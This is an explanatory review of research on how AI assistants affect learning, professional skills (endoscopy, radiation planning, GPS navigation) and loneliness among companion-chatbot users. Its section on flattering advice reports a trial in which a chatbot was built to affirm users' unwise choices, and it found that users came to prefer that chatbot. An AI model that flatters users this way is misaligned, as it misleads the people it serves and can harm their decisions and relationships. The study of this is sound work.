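Research and writing stand for the effort a student puts into each, and the two θs stand for how much she learns per unit of effort. An assistant that explains a difficult passage raises θᵣ, so she learns more from her reading. An assistant that writes the essay reduces her writing effort, so she loses what the writing would have taught her. At Middlebury, students with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. The test asked about facts and concepts, which students could pick up from reading.

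The model may also explain why the Turkish students learned less. They had already had the lesson, so there was little left to research, and nearly all the learning had to come from working the problems, which the chatbot did for them.

At Middlebury, students' results varied with how they used AI, much as in the other studies. About half of those who used it asked mainly for explanations, and their gains on the first test lasted. About a third had it draft the essay, and their essays were better only while they had the AI. The students again chose how to use it, so this is a correlation.

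Contractor and Reyes pooled 22 estimates from 13 other randomised trials and found that AI raised unaided scores by an average of 0.18 standard deviations. The estimates ranged widely, with losses mostly where AI could do the practice for learners and gains mostly where it coached them. Because the products differed so much, the average is little help in predicting how AI will affect a particular 14-year-old, but it is evidence against the idea that every use of AI impairs learning.

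Several of the gains came from schools. A later version of *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* describes a trial by Google's LearnLM team with 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used a guided-learning feature of Gemini in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, and they scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on an unaided test. That is a large effect for an educational programme, though Google was testing its own product. In an Italian high school, Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan (2025) replaced ordinary English homework with interactive GPT-4 sessions, and students learned at least as much as before.

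Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard built an AI tutor for a physics course and compared it with classes in which students solve problems and discuss them. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) reports that students learned more with the tutor, at least in the short run. But KQED points out that the "at-home" sessions were scheduled and supervised over Zoom. A student working at home without supervision could open a different chatbot in another tab.

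Even full solutions can help people who would otherwise be stuck. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people who practised maths. Those who could read solutions written by ChatGPT gained 17%, while those without help gained under 2%. This supports the case for showing beginners worked examples. A ten-session trial with 69 children and teenagers new to programming, which Contractor and Reyes include in their pool, supports it less strongly. An AI that wrote code helped some of them a great deal during training. On an unaided test afterwards, that group did about as well as those who had learned without it, and perhaps slightly better a week later.

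### What happened with calculators

In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies of pocket calculators, which many teachers and parents had feared would stop children learning arithmetic. They found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally got better at maths on paper too. The exception was the fourth grade (age nine or ten), where sustained use seemed to hold back the basic skills of average pupils. Aimee Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies found that using calculators in lessons did not hinder pupils' skills, even when they were tested without them.

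This is the best historical evidence that a tool can take over part of a subject without damaging the rest. However, it covers calculators that teachers had worked into their lessons, and a calculator does much less than an assistant. A pupil using a calculator to answer a question about two trains still has to work out what to divide by what, but with a chatbot she can paste in the question and copy the answer without learning that it involved division. A closer comparison may be a pupil using a calculator while learning long division, and the result for nine- and ten-year-olds suggests that this can do harm.

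### Studies that lasted a term or longer

Almost all of these trials were short. Chung, Zhang and colleagues, in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, looked at 44 studies of how ChatGPT affects learning and found that 31 lasted eight weeks or less.

Their own trial, one of the longest, ran for five months in 2025. Students at ten high schools in Taipei took a Python course with a chatbot that held back answers until they had made a real attempt. Half worked through a fixed series of problems. For the other half, software chose each problem based on how the student had done so far and what they had asked the chatbot. The students with individually chosen problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI. The analysis covers only 770 of the 1,047 students who started, mainly because many dropped out.

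Chung and colleagues equate the gain with as much as six to nine months of schooling, which The Hechinger Report calls "an eye-catching claim" for a five-month after-school course. The trial shows that a good choice of problems can keep helping for five months. Both groups had the chatbot, so it can't show whether the students would have learned more or less without AI. A trial that gave some pupils an ordinary assistant for a whole school year and others none would answer that question, but no such trial appears to have reported results yet.

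#### Eleven quarters of maths homework

The best substitute is a study of what students did on their own. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) used records from ALEKS, an online maths program with more than four million users a year. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with graph problems, which were much harder to give to a chatbot because the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If students were using AI, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to graph problems after ChatGPT came out.

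Over 11 quarters, the time students spent on word problems fell by 27% in college and 31% in high school, but by only 9% in middle school, with no detectable drop in fifth grade. Response times also fell on unsupervised college placement tests, but not on supervised ones.

Rismanchian and colleagues then looked at whether students could still solve the problems under supervision. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 70% of students would have got a problem right before, about 64% would now. The estimate is based on 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could be from 2% to 44%.

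In unsupervised tests, by contrast, the odds rose by 85%. This is good evidence that students use AI when nobody is watching. The researchers argue that only AI could explain both this rise and the fall under supervision, but the fall could have another cause. For example, students whose reading suffered during the pandemic might have more trouble with word problems than with graphs. The researchers also never observed anyone using AI, and the students whose study time they measured were not the ones who took the placement tests. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, though the company has no obvious interest in reporting that its users learn less.

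The effect grew from quarter to quarter, but so did the number of students using AI. The growth may therefore not reflect harm building up in individual students. If each user lost the same amount and the share of users doubled, the average loss would also double.

### From fifteen minutes to years of school

None of the short trials can show whether small losses add up. It is more reasonable to ask how much practice a student misses, and whether she ever makes it up, than to multiply the loss from one session by the number of sessions. If a 15-minute session lowers her skill by 0.2 standard deviations, a hundred sessions can't lower it by 20, because she doesn't have that much skill to lose.

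Suppose that each week, a pupil who does all her own problems closes 5% of the gap between what she can do and full mastery of a topic. A pupil who has an assistant do half of her problems, and learns nothing from those, closes only 2.5%.

| Weeks on the topic | Mastery, all her own work | Mastery, half her own work | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 22% | 18 points |
| 40 | 87% | 64% | 23 points |
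| 120 | almost 100% | 95% | 5 points |

These numbers are invented, but other numbers would give a similar pattern. The difference between the pupils grows at first and then shrinks because the first pupil has little left to learn. If schools stayed on one topic for long enough, the second pupil would nearly catch up, but a test after ten weeks would not show this.

But schools move on to new topics. Suppose the class starts one after 40 weeks, and each pupil learns it more slowly the less she has mastered of the first. After another 40 weeks, the first pupil has mastered 83% of the new topic and the second 47%. The difference has grown from 23 points to 36, although the second pupil hasn't used the assistant any more than before. This is the strongest reason to expect losses to build up in subjects like maths, where pupils need fractions for algebra and algebra for calculus. It applies much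 less to history, where a pupil who learned little about the Romans can still do well on the Cold War.

Teaching software such as ALEKS could make this worse. ALEKS uses a student's answers to determine what she is ready for, so if a chatbot supplied them, the program may overestimate what she knows and give her harder problems. She then has more reason to ask the chatbot. Liu and colleagues propose a similar loop in people's expectations. Someone used to getting answers in seconds may find ten minutes of work unusually tiring, ask for help sooner, and become even less used to working alone. They didn't test this, and their participants used the assistant only once.

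More capable assistants would also leave students less to do. Some developers in Shen and Tamkin's study spent up to 11 minutes working out what to ask the chatbot, and they may have learned something from doing so. A coding agent that completes the whole task from one instruction would remove that step too, and the researchers expect it to harm learning more than the chatbot did.

#### Whether students would adapt

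The losses could level off if students noticed them and changed how they worked, but the evidence on whether they notice is mixed. The high school students in Bastani's study did not. The developers who had used AI rated their own learning lower than those who had not, and some said they had been "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention to Trio. At Middlebury, students who had used AI guessed its effect on their scores fairly accurately. Adults and college students may be better than high school students at noticing, or it may be easier to notice that you can't explain a piece of code than that you are slightly worse at combinatorics.

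Bastani and colleagues also recorded how students' messages changed over the four sessions. Students with the tutor gradually asked for fewer answers and more often showed it their own attempts or asked for help with a step, while those with the plain chatbot mostly kept asking for answers. Four sessions is a short period, but the pattern suggests that students learn to use an assistant well when they can't copy from it, and that more time with it may not be enough on its own.

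Losses could turn into gains if students spent the time they saved on something that taught them more, as the Middlebury students did when they wrote less and read more. A pupil who used to give up on algebra might also keep going because she can get help at ten at night. In the calculation above, she would then do more problems herself than she would have without the assistant, even if it did half of them. A pupil who was already doing all her homework would have to learn twice as much from each problem she still did herself to break even.

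How soon a pupil discovers that she hasn't learned the material depends on how the school tests her. In the Turkish trial, the exam came minutes after the practice, so anyone who compared the two sets of results could see the loss the same day. A pupil who sits a short test without AI every few weeks would find out within a term that she can't do the problems, while there is still time to practise. If her marks come mostly from homework, she may not find out until the final exam.

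## Skills lost after they were learned: endoscopists, hospital staff and drivers

Skilled professionals often leave a record of their work, so researchers can look for deskilling by comparing their later work with their earlier work. Colonoscopy suits this comparison unusually well. An endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to die of bowel cancer later.

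Many hospitals now have AI that marks anything in the endoscopy video that looks like a growth. It is far narrower than ChatGPT, but it takes over part of a task that the doctor used to do alone.

### The Polish colonoscopies

Four Polish centres introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. It came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months or so before the tool was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The same 19 endoscopists did both sets, and each had already done at least 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

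This before-and-after design rules out differences in talent or training, but not the effects of anything else that changed that winter. Because the date decided whether AI was on, doctors could hardly save their easy cases for days without it, but the winter's patients may still have differed from the autumn's.

The winter patients included more men (45% against 38%), which should have raised detection, and were slightly younger, which should have lowered it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. The effect of workload is harder to rule out. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed slots for people on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully. Most of the searching happens while the doctor withdraws the camera,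 and the researchers had no data on how long each doctor took to do this. People from the waiting list may also have had fewer adenomas.

Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low results to be followed by more ordinary ones, could also explain the decline. The centre with the best rate, 39.7%, fell by 12 points, while the two that started at about 22% fell by roughly 1 and 4 points. The five women among the endoscopists went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be chance. The five women account for about two thirds of the decline. They may have had more skill to lose, or their results that autumn may have been unusually good by chance.

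On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This is also puzzling, because they had found more unaided in the autumn, and AI had raised detection by 8 percentage points on average in 20 randomised trials. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that those trials exaggerated the benefit because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without AI. It seems at least as likely that the new patients had fewer adenomas or that the doctors were rushed, either of which would have lowered detection both with and without AI.

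Three months is also very quick for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without AI, which would be more a lapse of attention than a loss of knowledge. If so, they might recover within weeks of no longer using AI, but the study didn't follow them to find out. The number of advanced adenomas they found per colonoscopy did not change, so any extra growths they missed were probably at an early stage.

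*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study. Replying to letters about the study, Budzyń and two co-authors called it "hypothesis-generating".

### Japan and the United States

Doctors at a Japanese centre showed no such decline over three years. The centre put AI in half of its endoscopy units and spread patients equally between the rooms. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, used records from January 2021 to December 2023 to match 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They tracked detection with a running total called CUSUM, which in its simplest form is

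new total = old total + (result − expected rate)

The result is 1 if the doctor finds an adenoma and 0 if not. With an expected rate of 25%, the line ends where it started for a doctor who finds adenomas in 25 of 100 patients, and five points lower for one who finds them in 20. A lasting loss of skill would make the line bend downwards, but this didn't happen among colonoscopies without AI. Doctors who had detected adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was introduced kept improving, and the others stayed about the same.

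No group of doctors at the centre worked without AI throughout, so growing experience or better equipment could have hidden a small loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an otherwise enthusiastic editorial, also points out that the research team included developers of the AI system. Regular practice without AI may have protected the Japanese doctors, but the Polish doctors also did nearly half their colonoscopies without it. A dip in skill in the first few months followed by recovery would fit both studies, though neither tested for this pattern.

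The letters that followed were mostly about a different danger, that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. Henry and East (2026) suggested this in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, after noticing that the Japanese doctors had found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. Okumura answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small, 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and that the cancers averaged 2 cm across. A doctor is unlikely to overlook a growth that size because of a box on the screen, so the two groups of patients probably differed in some way the matching missed.

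For high-grade adenomas, the most abnormal kind, the reply gives rates of 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it, but the counts are closer, at 79 and 72 in groups of equal size. The percentages seem to be shares of all the growths found, so they would fall if AI simply found more tiny ones. The dispute is about what doctors miss while AI is running, not about deskilling.

#### A trial with 139 hospitals

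The US Veterans Health Administration gave AI to 42 randomly selected facilities, while 97 others did not get it. Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, analysed about 334,000 colonoscopies from before and after the AI was introduced. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, so AI added about 5 percentage points. The gain was about the same for doctors regardless of their earlier detection rate.

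The control group also shows how large regression to the mean can be. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, 55% of the doctors who had been below a 40% detection rate reached it after AI was introduced, as did 20% of such doctors at facilities without AI. Without a control group, the researchers would have credited AI with all of the improvement. The Polish study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the decline it found would have happened anyway.

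However, the American trial can't show whether doctors lost any skill. The researchers had no record of which colonoscopies used AI, and about three quarters of the doctors who answered a survey said they used it in more than 80% of screening and surveillance colonoscopies, so their unaided detection could have fallen a lot without lowering the overall figures. Dominitz and colleagues write that deskilling "remains undetermined". Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that an editorial published with the trial expressed more concern about trainees, whose weaknesses AI might hide until they have to work without it.

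The American trial shows whether buying AI will raise a hospital's detection now, and the Japanese study shows whether unaided detection visibly declined over several years at one centre. The Polish study shows that a group of doctors found less without AI than they had a few months earlier, but it doesn't show why. To find out whether AI causes such a loss, researchers would need randomly chosen hospitals, as in the US, and days with AI switched off, as in Poland. The veterans' hospitals can no longer provide the comparison because the administration has decided to buy the devices for all of them.

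### A year in radiation oncology

Few professions have a measure like the detection rate, so researchers often rely on what people notice about themselves. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues spent a year with 42 staff of a North American hospital system that had adopted an AI for planning radiation treatment. The AI proposes how much radiation the tumour and surrounding organs should receive, and staff review and adjust the plan. The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which they watched staff think aloud as they worked.

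In the early months, planning was 15% faster and the plans were slightly better, but Ehsan and colleagues also describe "asymptomatic" changes in how staff worked and judged plans. One dosimetrist, who works out the details of plans, used to draw up three or four candidates by hand. Now she often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's version. A senior oncologist said "My intuition is rusting", because he less often sensed immediately that something was wrong with a complex plan. No errors followed, so the problem did not show up in the hospital's figures. At this stage, it would have been hard to tell whether these changes were the start of a slow harm or a sensible way to save effort.

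After about six months, staff began to describe what the researchers call "chronic harms". By month nine, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. A physicist said he sometimes doubted himself when he disagreed with the AI. Staff had called the AI a "teammate" early on, but later some feared becoming "AI babysitters" or "button-pushers". Ehsan and colleagues treat this threat to professional identity as a third stage.

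A minority found ways to stay in practice. One made a plan without the AI at least once a week. A physicist started a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the AI's output before running it, and the closest guess won a coffee. Research on memory suggests that this kind of self-testing with immediate feedback should work better than reading the AI's plan and agreeing with it. An oncologist decided to do a review with the AI off whenever he approved three cases in a row without really checking them. Nobody measured whether any of these habits preserved skill.

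Interviews and observation can reveal changes that no dashboard records, such as the dosimetrist's missing candidate plans, but they are much worse at showing how large a loss is. The closest the study came to testing skills without AI was an informal exercise in which a couple of dosimetrists made a plan from scratch. They took longer than they used to, but the paper gives no earlier timings for comparison. Participants may also have picked up phrases like "rusting" from one another in the workshops. Partway through the study, the researchers added a display showing when colleagues had overridden the AI and why, so they were no longer observing an ordinary workplace.

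The staff also had jobs to protect, which gave them a reason to stress how valuable and fragile their skills were, even if everything they said was true. One team used records of the AI's mistakes to prevent a staff reduction. But the Turkish students who copied from a chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less, so the staff could equally have lost more skill than they realised.

### Drivers who use GPS

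Dahmani and Bohbot's *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020) is the best-known study of GPS and memory. It began with 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, who learned where objects were hidden in virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks such as mountains and trees. In one maze, the researchers then showed the paths in new combinations, which favoured people who had learned the layout over those who had only memorised the turns. Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use did slightly worse on several measures, with correlations of around −0.2.

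About three years later, 13 of the 50 participants came back. The researchers hadn't planned a follow-up, and many of the others had moved away or couldn't be reached. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime declined more on the second trial with recombined paths (r = −0.68, 95% confidence interval −0.91 to −0.10) and drew poorer maps of the other maze (r = −0.52).

A sample of thirteen people is far too small to be conclusive. Dahmani and Bohbot compared 11 measures of navigation with two measures of GPS use, and 7 of the 22 correlations were statistically significant in a test that looked only for effects in the expected direction. In an ordinary two-sided test, a correlation in a group this small would have to exceed about 0.60 to be significant, and only four would. The two parts of the study also gave different results for the first trial with recombined paths, which was linked to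 GPS use among the 50 drivers but not among the 13 (r = 0.05).

Poor navigators might also use GPS more because they get lost. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this explanation on the grounds that drivers who used GPS for more hours did not rate their sense of direction as worse. But those ratings did not predict performance in the mazes well, and people who rated themselves highly did slightly worse with the recombined paths. A driver could depend on GPS because they navigate badly and still not report a poor sense of direction. Later studies reviewed in *How is GPS used?* link dependence on GPS to a worse self-rated sense of direction and more anxiety about finding the way, which would fit either explanation.

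### Which skills are worth keeping

Many drivers would still use GPS even if it weakens their ability to navigate. Doctors have also given up skills before. In Tanner's *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they no longer need to, because they can treat many of those complications with the same technology.

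An old skill is still worth having if the tool might fail. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes accountants who had used an automated system for more than ten years. When it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. How much this matters depends partly on p, the share of the work that people do with the tool:

net gain = p × gain with the tool − (1 − p) × loss without it

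Suppose AI adds 4.9 points to adenoma detection, as in the American trial, and detection without it falls by 6 points, as in Poland. Patients as a group would benefit as long as doctors had AI for more than 55% of colonoscopies. At 95%, the net gain would be about 4.4 points. These figures come from very different hospitals and only illustrate the trade-off between better detection with AI and worse detection without it. The average also understates the danger of a failure that affects everyone at once. A dosimetrist in the radiation study feared what would happen if the AI went down for a week. Her colleagues would be no better practiced than she was.

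People also need skills to notice when a working tool is wrong. These skills are hard to maintain because a good tool gives people little practice at catching errors. In an invented example, an AI makes mistakes in 5% of cases and staff miss a fifth of them, so 1% of patients get a faulty plan. A better AI makes mistakes in only 1% of cases, but staff now see so few that they miss four fifths of them. The share of patients with faulty plans falls only to 0.8%, although the AI makes a fifth as many mistakes.

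In their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that losing practice at one task can be harmless if doctors turn their attention to something more useful. For example, an endoscopist who lets AI spot growths could concentrate on getting a clear view of the whole bowel wall, since AI can't mark a growth the camera doesn't show. They recommend scheduled practice with AI off and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. These measures are sensible but largely untested. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers on the Polish study, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

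People can value a skill even if they will never need it. One participant in the radiation study didn't want to only sign off the AI's work, and asked what all the training would have been for. A patient might reasonably care more about getting a good plan quickly. A driver can decide for herself whether knowing her way around a city is worth the effort. But an oncologist's skill also matters to her patients, and her hospital largely decides how much time she gets to practise it.

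## Companion chatbots, loneliness and emotional dependence

Friendship has no measure like an endoscopist's detection rate, so researchers who study companionship mostly ask people how they feel. Companies design companion chatbots, such as Replika and the characters on Character.AI, to act as a friend, partner or confidant, but many people also use general-purpose assistants for this. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, 33% of whom had turned to AI for company or comfort in the previous year. Only 4% did so daily, and most used an assistant such as ChatGPT.

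Loneliness is the feeling of lacking close company, so someone can be lonely around other people, or be alone without feeling lonely. Loneliness can lead someone to talk to a chatbot, and talking to a chatbot could also cause loneliness. Most of the difficulty in this research is telling these two effects apart.

### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial by researchers from MIT and OpenAI. Its 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, which resembles addiction.

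Neither the type of voice nor the type of conversation had a statistically significant effect on any of these outcomes. Each text or voice group had about 327 people, which gave the trial an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.22 standard deviations between two groups. A large effect of voice over four weeks therefore looks unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. People who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more drawn to it, were more dependent on it. These results come from the same trial, but the researchers didn't assign how much anyone used or trusted the chatbot.

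Suppose 50 of 100 participants go through a break-up during the month. They talk to the chatbot for 20 minutes a day and average 45 on a loneliness scale. The other 50 talk for five minutes a day and average 35. The heavy users are ten points lonelier even if the chatbot affects nobody. Random assignment puts about as many break-ups in the voice groups as in the text group, but it doesn't balance them between heavy and light users. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start wouldn't remove the gap, because the break-ups came later.

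Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so comparing the versions would have shown no effect if they had all made people lonelier by the same amount.

### Chatbot or no chatbot

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and used screenshots to check compliance. Among the 155 who finished, Replika had no significant effect on loneliness or on social health, a scale that covers belonging and satisfaction with relationships. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial had an 80% or better chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least about 0.45 standard deviations. The result makes a large change within three weeks unlikely, but provides little evidence about smaller changes.

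For a while, Replika users wanted someone to talk to more than people playing word games did. They scored about 1.9 on a five-point scale on days 7 and 14, compared with 1.5 for the word-game group, but the difference had gone by day 21. Talking to Replika may have made people want more company or left them unsatisfied, and their answers don't distinguish between the two.

Participants who thought of Replika as more humanlike said it had affected their relationships more, mostly for the better, but their social health scores showed no such pattern. Some participants attributed a mind to the word games, and they too tended to report larger effects on their social lives. Part of the link may therefore come from how people fill in questionnaires.

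SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes another trial, in which Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, and her colleagues divided nearly 300 first-semester students into three groups for two weeks. One group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another chatted daily with a highly supportive AI companion, and the third wrote a sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. But new students are surrounded by possible friends and might go on to meet the person they texted, while a housebound 70-year-old may have no similar opportunity.

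*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* reports results more favourable to chatbots. Talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person, and better than watching YouTube videos. In a further week-long study, people consistently felt less lonely just after using the companion. This doesn't contradict Li's result, since a chatbot could relieve loneliness every evening without making a person less lonely after a fortnight.

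Chatbots may also help people get on with each other. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), people who used AI for social and emotional support became more comfortable asking it for help with personal problems and stress. Some said its suggestions had helped them handle difficulties with other people and improved those relationships. These are self-reports, but they describe a benefit that a loneliness scale could easily miss.

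### Enjoying it less and missing it more

Kirk and colleagues followed up their survey of British adults with a trial in the same people. Each participant talked to a version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how much the model's replies encouraged a relationship. The warmest versions joked, expressed emotion, claimed experiences of their own and showed an interest in the user's life, while the coldest were formal and impersonal.

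The researchers set the model's warmth with a steering vector, a list of numbers they added to the model's internal calculations to make it warmer or subtracted to make it colder. They could multiply the vector by 0.5 or 1 to vary its strength, much as a drug trial tests different doses. They also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and gave some of them a model that could draw on earlier conversations.

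| Measure, scored 0–100 | Warm models compared with cold ones | Trend over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 7.4 points higher | Fell with warm models, rose with cold ones |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 points higher | Fell 1.7 points a week overall, faster with warmer models |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher | Rose 1.9 points a week overall, faster with warmer models |

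In the first session, participants rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But participants became sadder about conversations ending, and those with warm models reported a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between "wanting" and "liking", a pattern known from addiction research.

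This result shows that short-term ratings can mislead developers who train assistants on them. A developer who collected ratings only after the first conversation would have overestimated how much people would like the warm models a month later.

The signs of attachment call for some caution. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model. Sadness about an ending is milder than emotional dependence, which involves needing a chatbot for comfort. The researchers also let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as in a separate study in which people had spoken to the model only once, but participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

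Kirk and colleagues then looked at individuals and found that 23% wanted the model more while liking it less. About 68% of participants showed rising sadness and 41% showed falling enjoyment, so if the two trends were unrelated, 28% would show both, which is more than the study found.

The randomised comparison is more informative. One more person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a warm model instead of a cold one. Among people who also discussed personal matters, it was one more for every 11. The researchers used one-sided tests, which look for an effect in only one direction. In an ordinary two-sided test, the result for warmth alone would be borderline, but the result for warmth combined with personal topics would still be strong.

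None of this showed up in participants' health. On a combined score for loneliness and social connection, warm models differed from cold ones by 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10). On depression, anxiety and well-being, the difference was zero, plus or minus 0.05. These estimates are precise enough to show that a month with a warm chatbot, compared with a cold one, had little effect on loneliness in either direction.

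People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. Dwelling on one's troubles every weekday for a month might have this effect even without AI.

Moderate warmth had the largest effects on appeal and attachment, and the most effusive version put people off. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was somewhat less warm than this, but models had been getting warmer since 2023.

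### Flattering advice and satisfaction with friends

Warmth differs from flattery, since a cheerful friend can still tell someone she is wrong. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested flattery in a three-week trial with 1,364 US adults, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Participants in three groups each had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that, depending on the group, affirmed whatever they thought, stayed impartial or challenged them. A fourth group had no AI.

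People who used the flattering version were less satisfied with their real social lives than people who used the neutral one, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 (d = 0.20), but they spent just as much time with others. They were also nearly as willing to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family. This willingness appeared early and persisted, so the trial doesn't show it building up week by week.

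Of the four main outcomes the researchers had named in advance, only willingness to ask the AI clearly changed. Flattery didn't significantly affect how well participants felt other people understood them, and it didn't make them less open to being wrong or more inclined to rate themselves above others. The researchers had also listed satisfaction with social life in advance, but as an exploratory measure rather than a main test.

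It is also unclear which version caused the difference in satisfaction, because the researchers tracked satisfaction weekly and the group without AI filled in surveys only at the start and end. Flattery may have lowered satisfaction, or the impartial version may have raised it by helping people with their problems.

Ibrahim and colleagues think people came to judge their friends by the standard of the chatbot. Participants felt better understood by people than by the AI, by 0.56 points with the neutral version but only 0.13 with the flattering one. A statistical analysis linked the smaller gap to lower satisfaction, but this link is a correlation because the experiment did not assign how understood participants felt. Another possible explanation is that flattery makes people blame their friends and relatives for conflicts, but a separate experiment with 1,099 people found no sign of that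 after one conversation.

The effect could be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, so that agreement could do harm. But it could also be larger, because many assistants now remember their users, whereas the chatbot in the trial forgot each conversation afterwards. People who like flattery may also find it hard to avoid. In another experiment, 500 participants tried all three versions without labels, and 55% wanted to continue with the flattering one.

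### Following users for a year

The longest controlled study that Mitchell and colleagues review lasted 12 weeks. For longer periods, researchers have to follow people who choose how much to use a chatbot. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the US, Canada and Australia up to four times, four months apart. At any one time, between 26% and 30% were using chatbots socially, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

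With repeated surveys, researchers can test both directions at once. In its simplest form, such an analysis fits two equations:

loneliness next time = a × loneliness now + b × chatbot use now

chatbot use next time = c × chatbot use now + d × loneliness now

The numbers a and c measure how much people stay as they were. Both b and d can be above zero. A positive b means that among people who are equally lonely now, those who use chatbots more tend to be lonelier four months later. A positive d means that among people who use chatbots equally now, the lonelier ones tend to use them more later.

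Folk and Dunn found that loneliness and chatbot use each predicted the other when they measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt. People who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated at the next survey. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict feeling less connected.

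One explanation is that chatbots affect a passing feeling of isolation without weakening someone's actual ties. The broader measure is also more stable, and it hardly changes in four months, which leaves little for chatbot use to predict. Or the result for the single question may be a fluke, since one question is a noisy measure and Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory. They advise against drawing strong conclusions.

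A third factor could still explain both loneliness and chatbot use, and Folk and Dunn tested some obvious candidates. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that events such as moving house or a break-up didn't predict more chatbot use later. A break-up is therefore a less likely explanation, but slower changes, such as worsening health, could still be responsible. Fewer than half the participants completed all four surveys.

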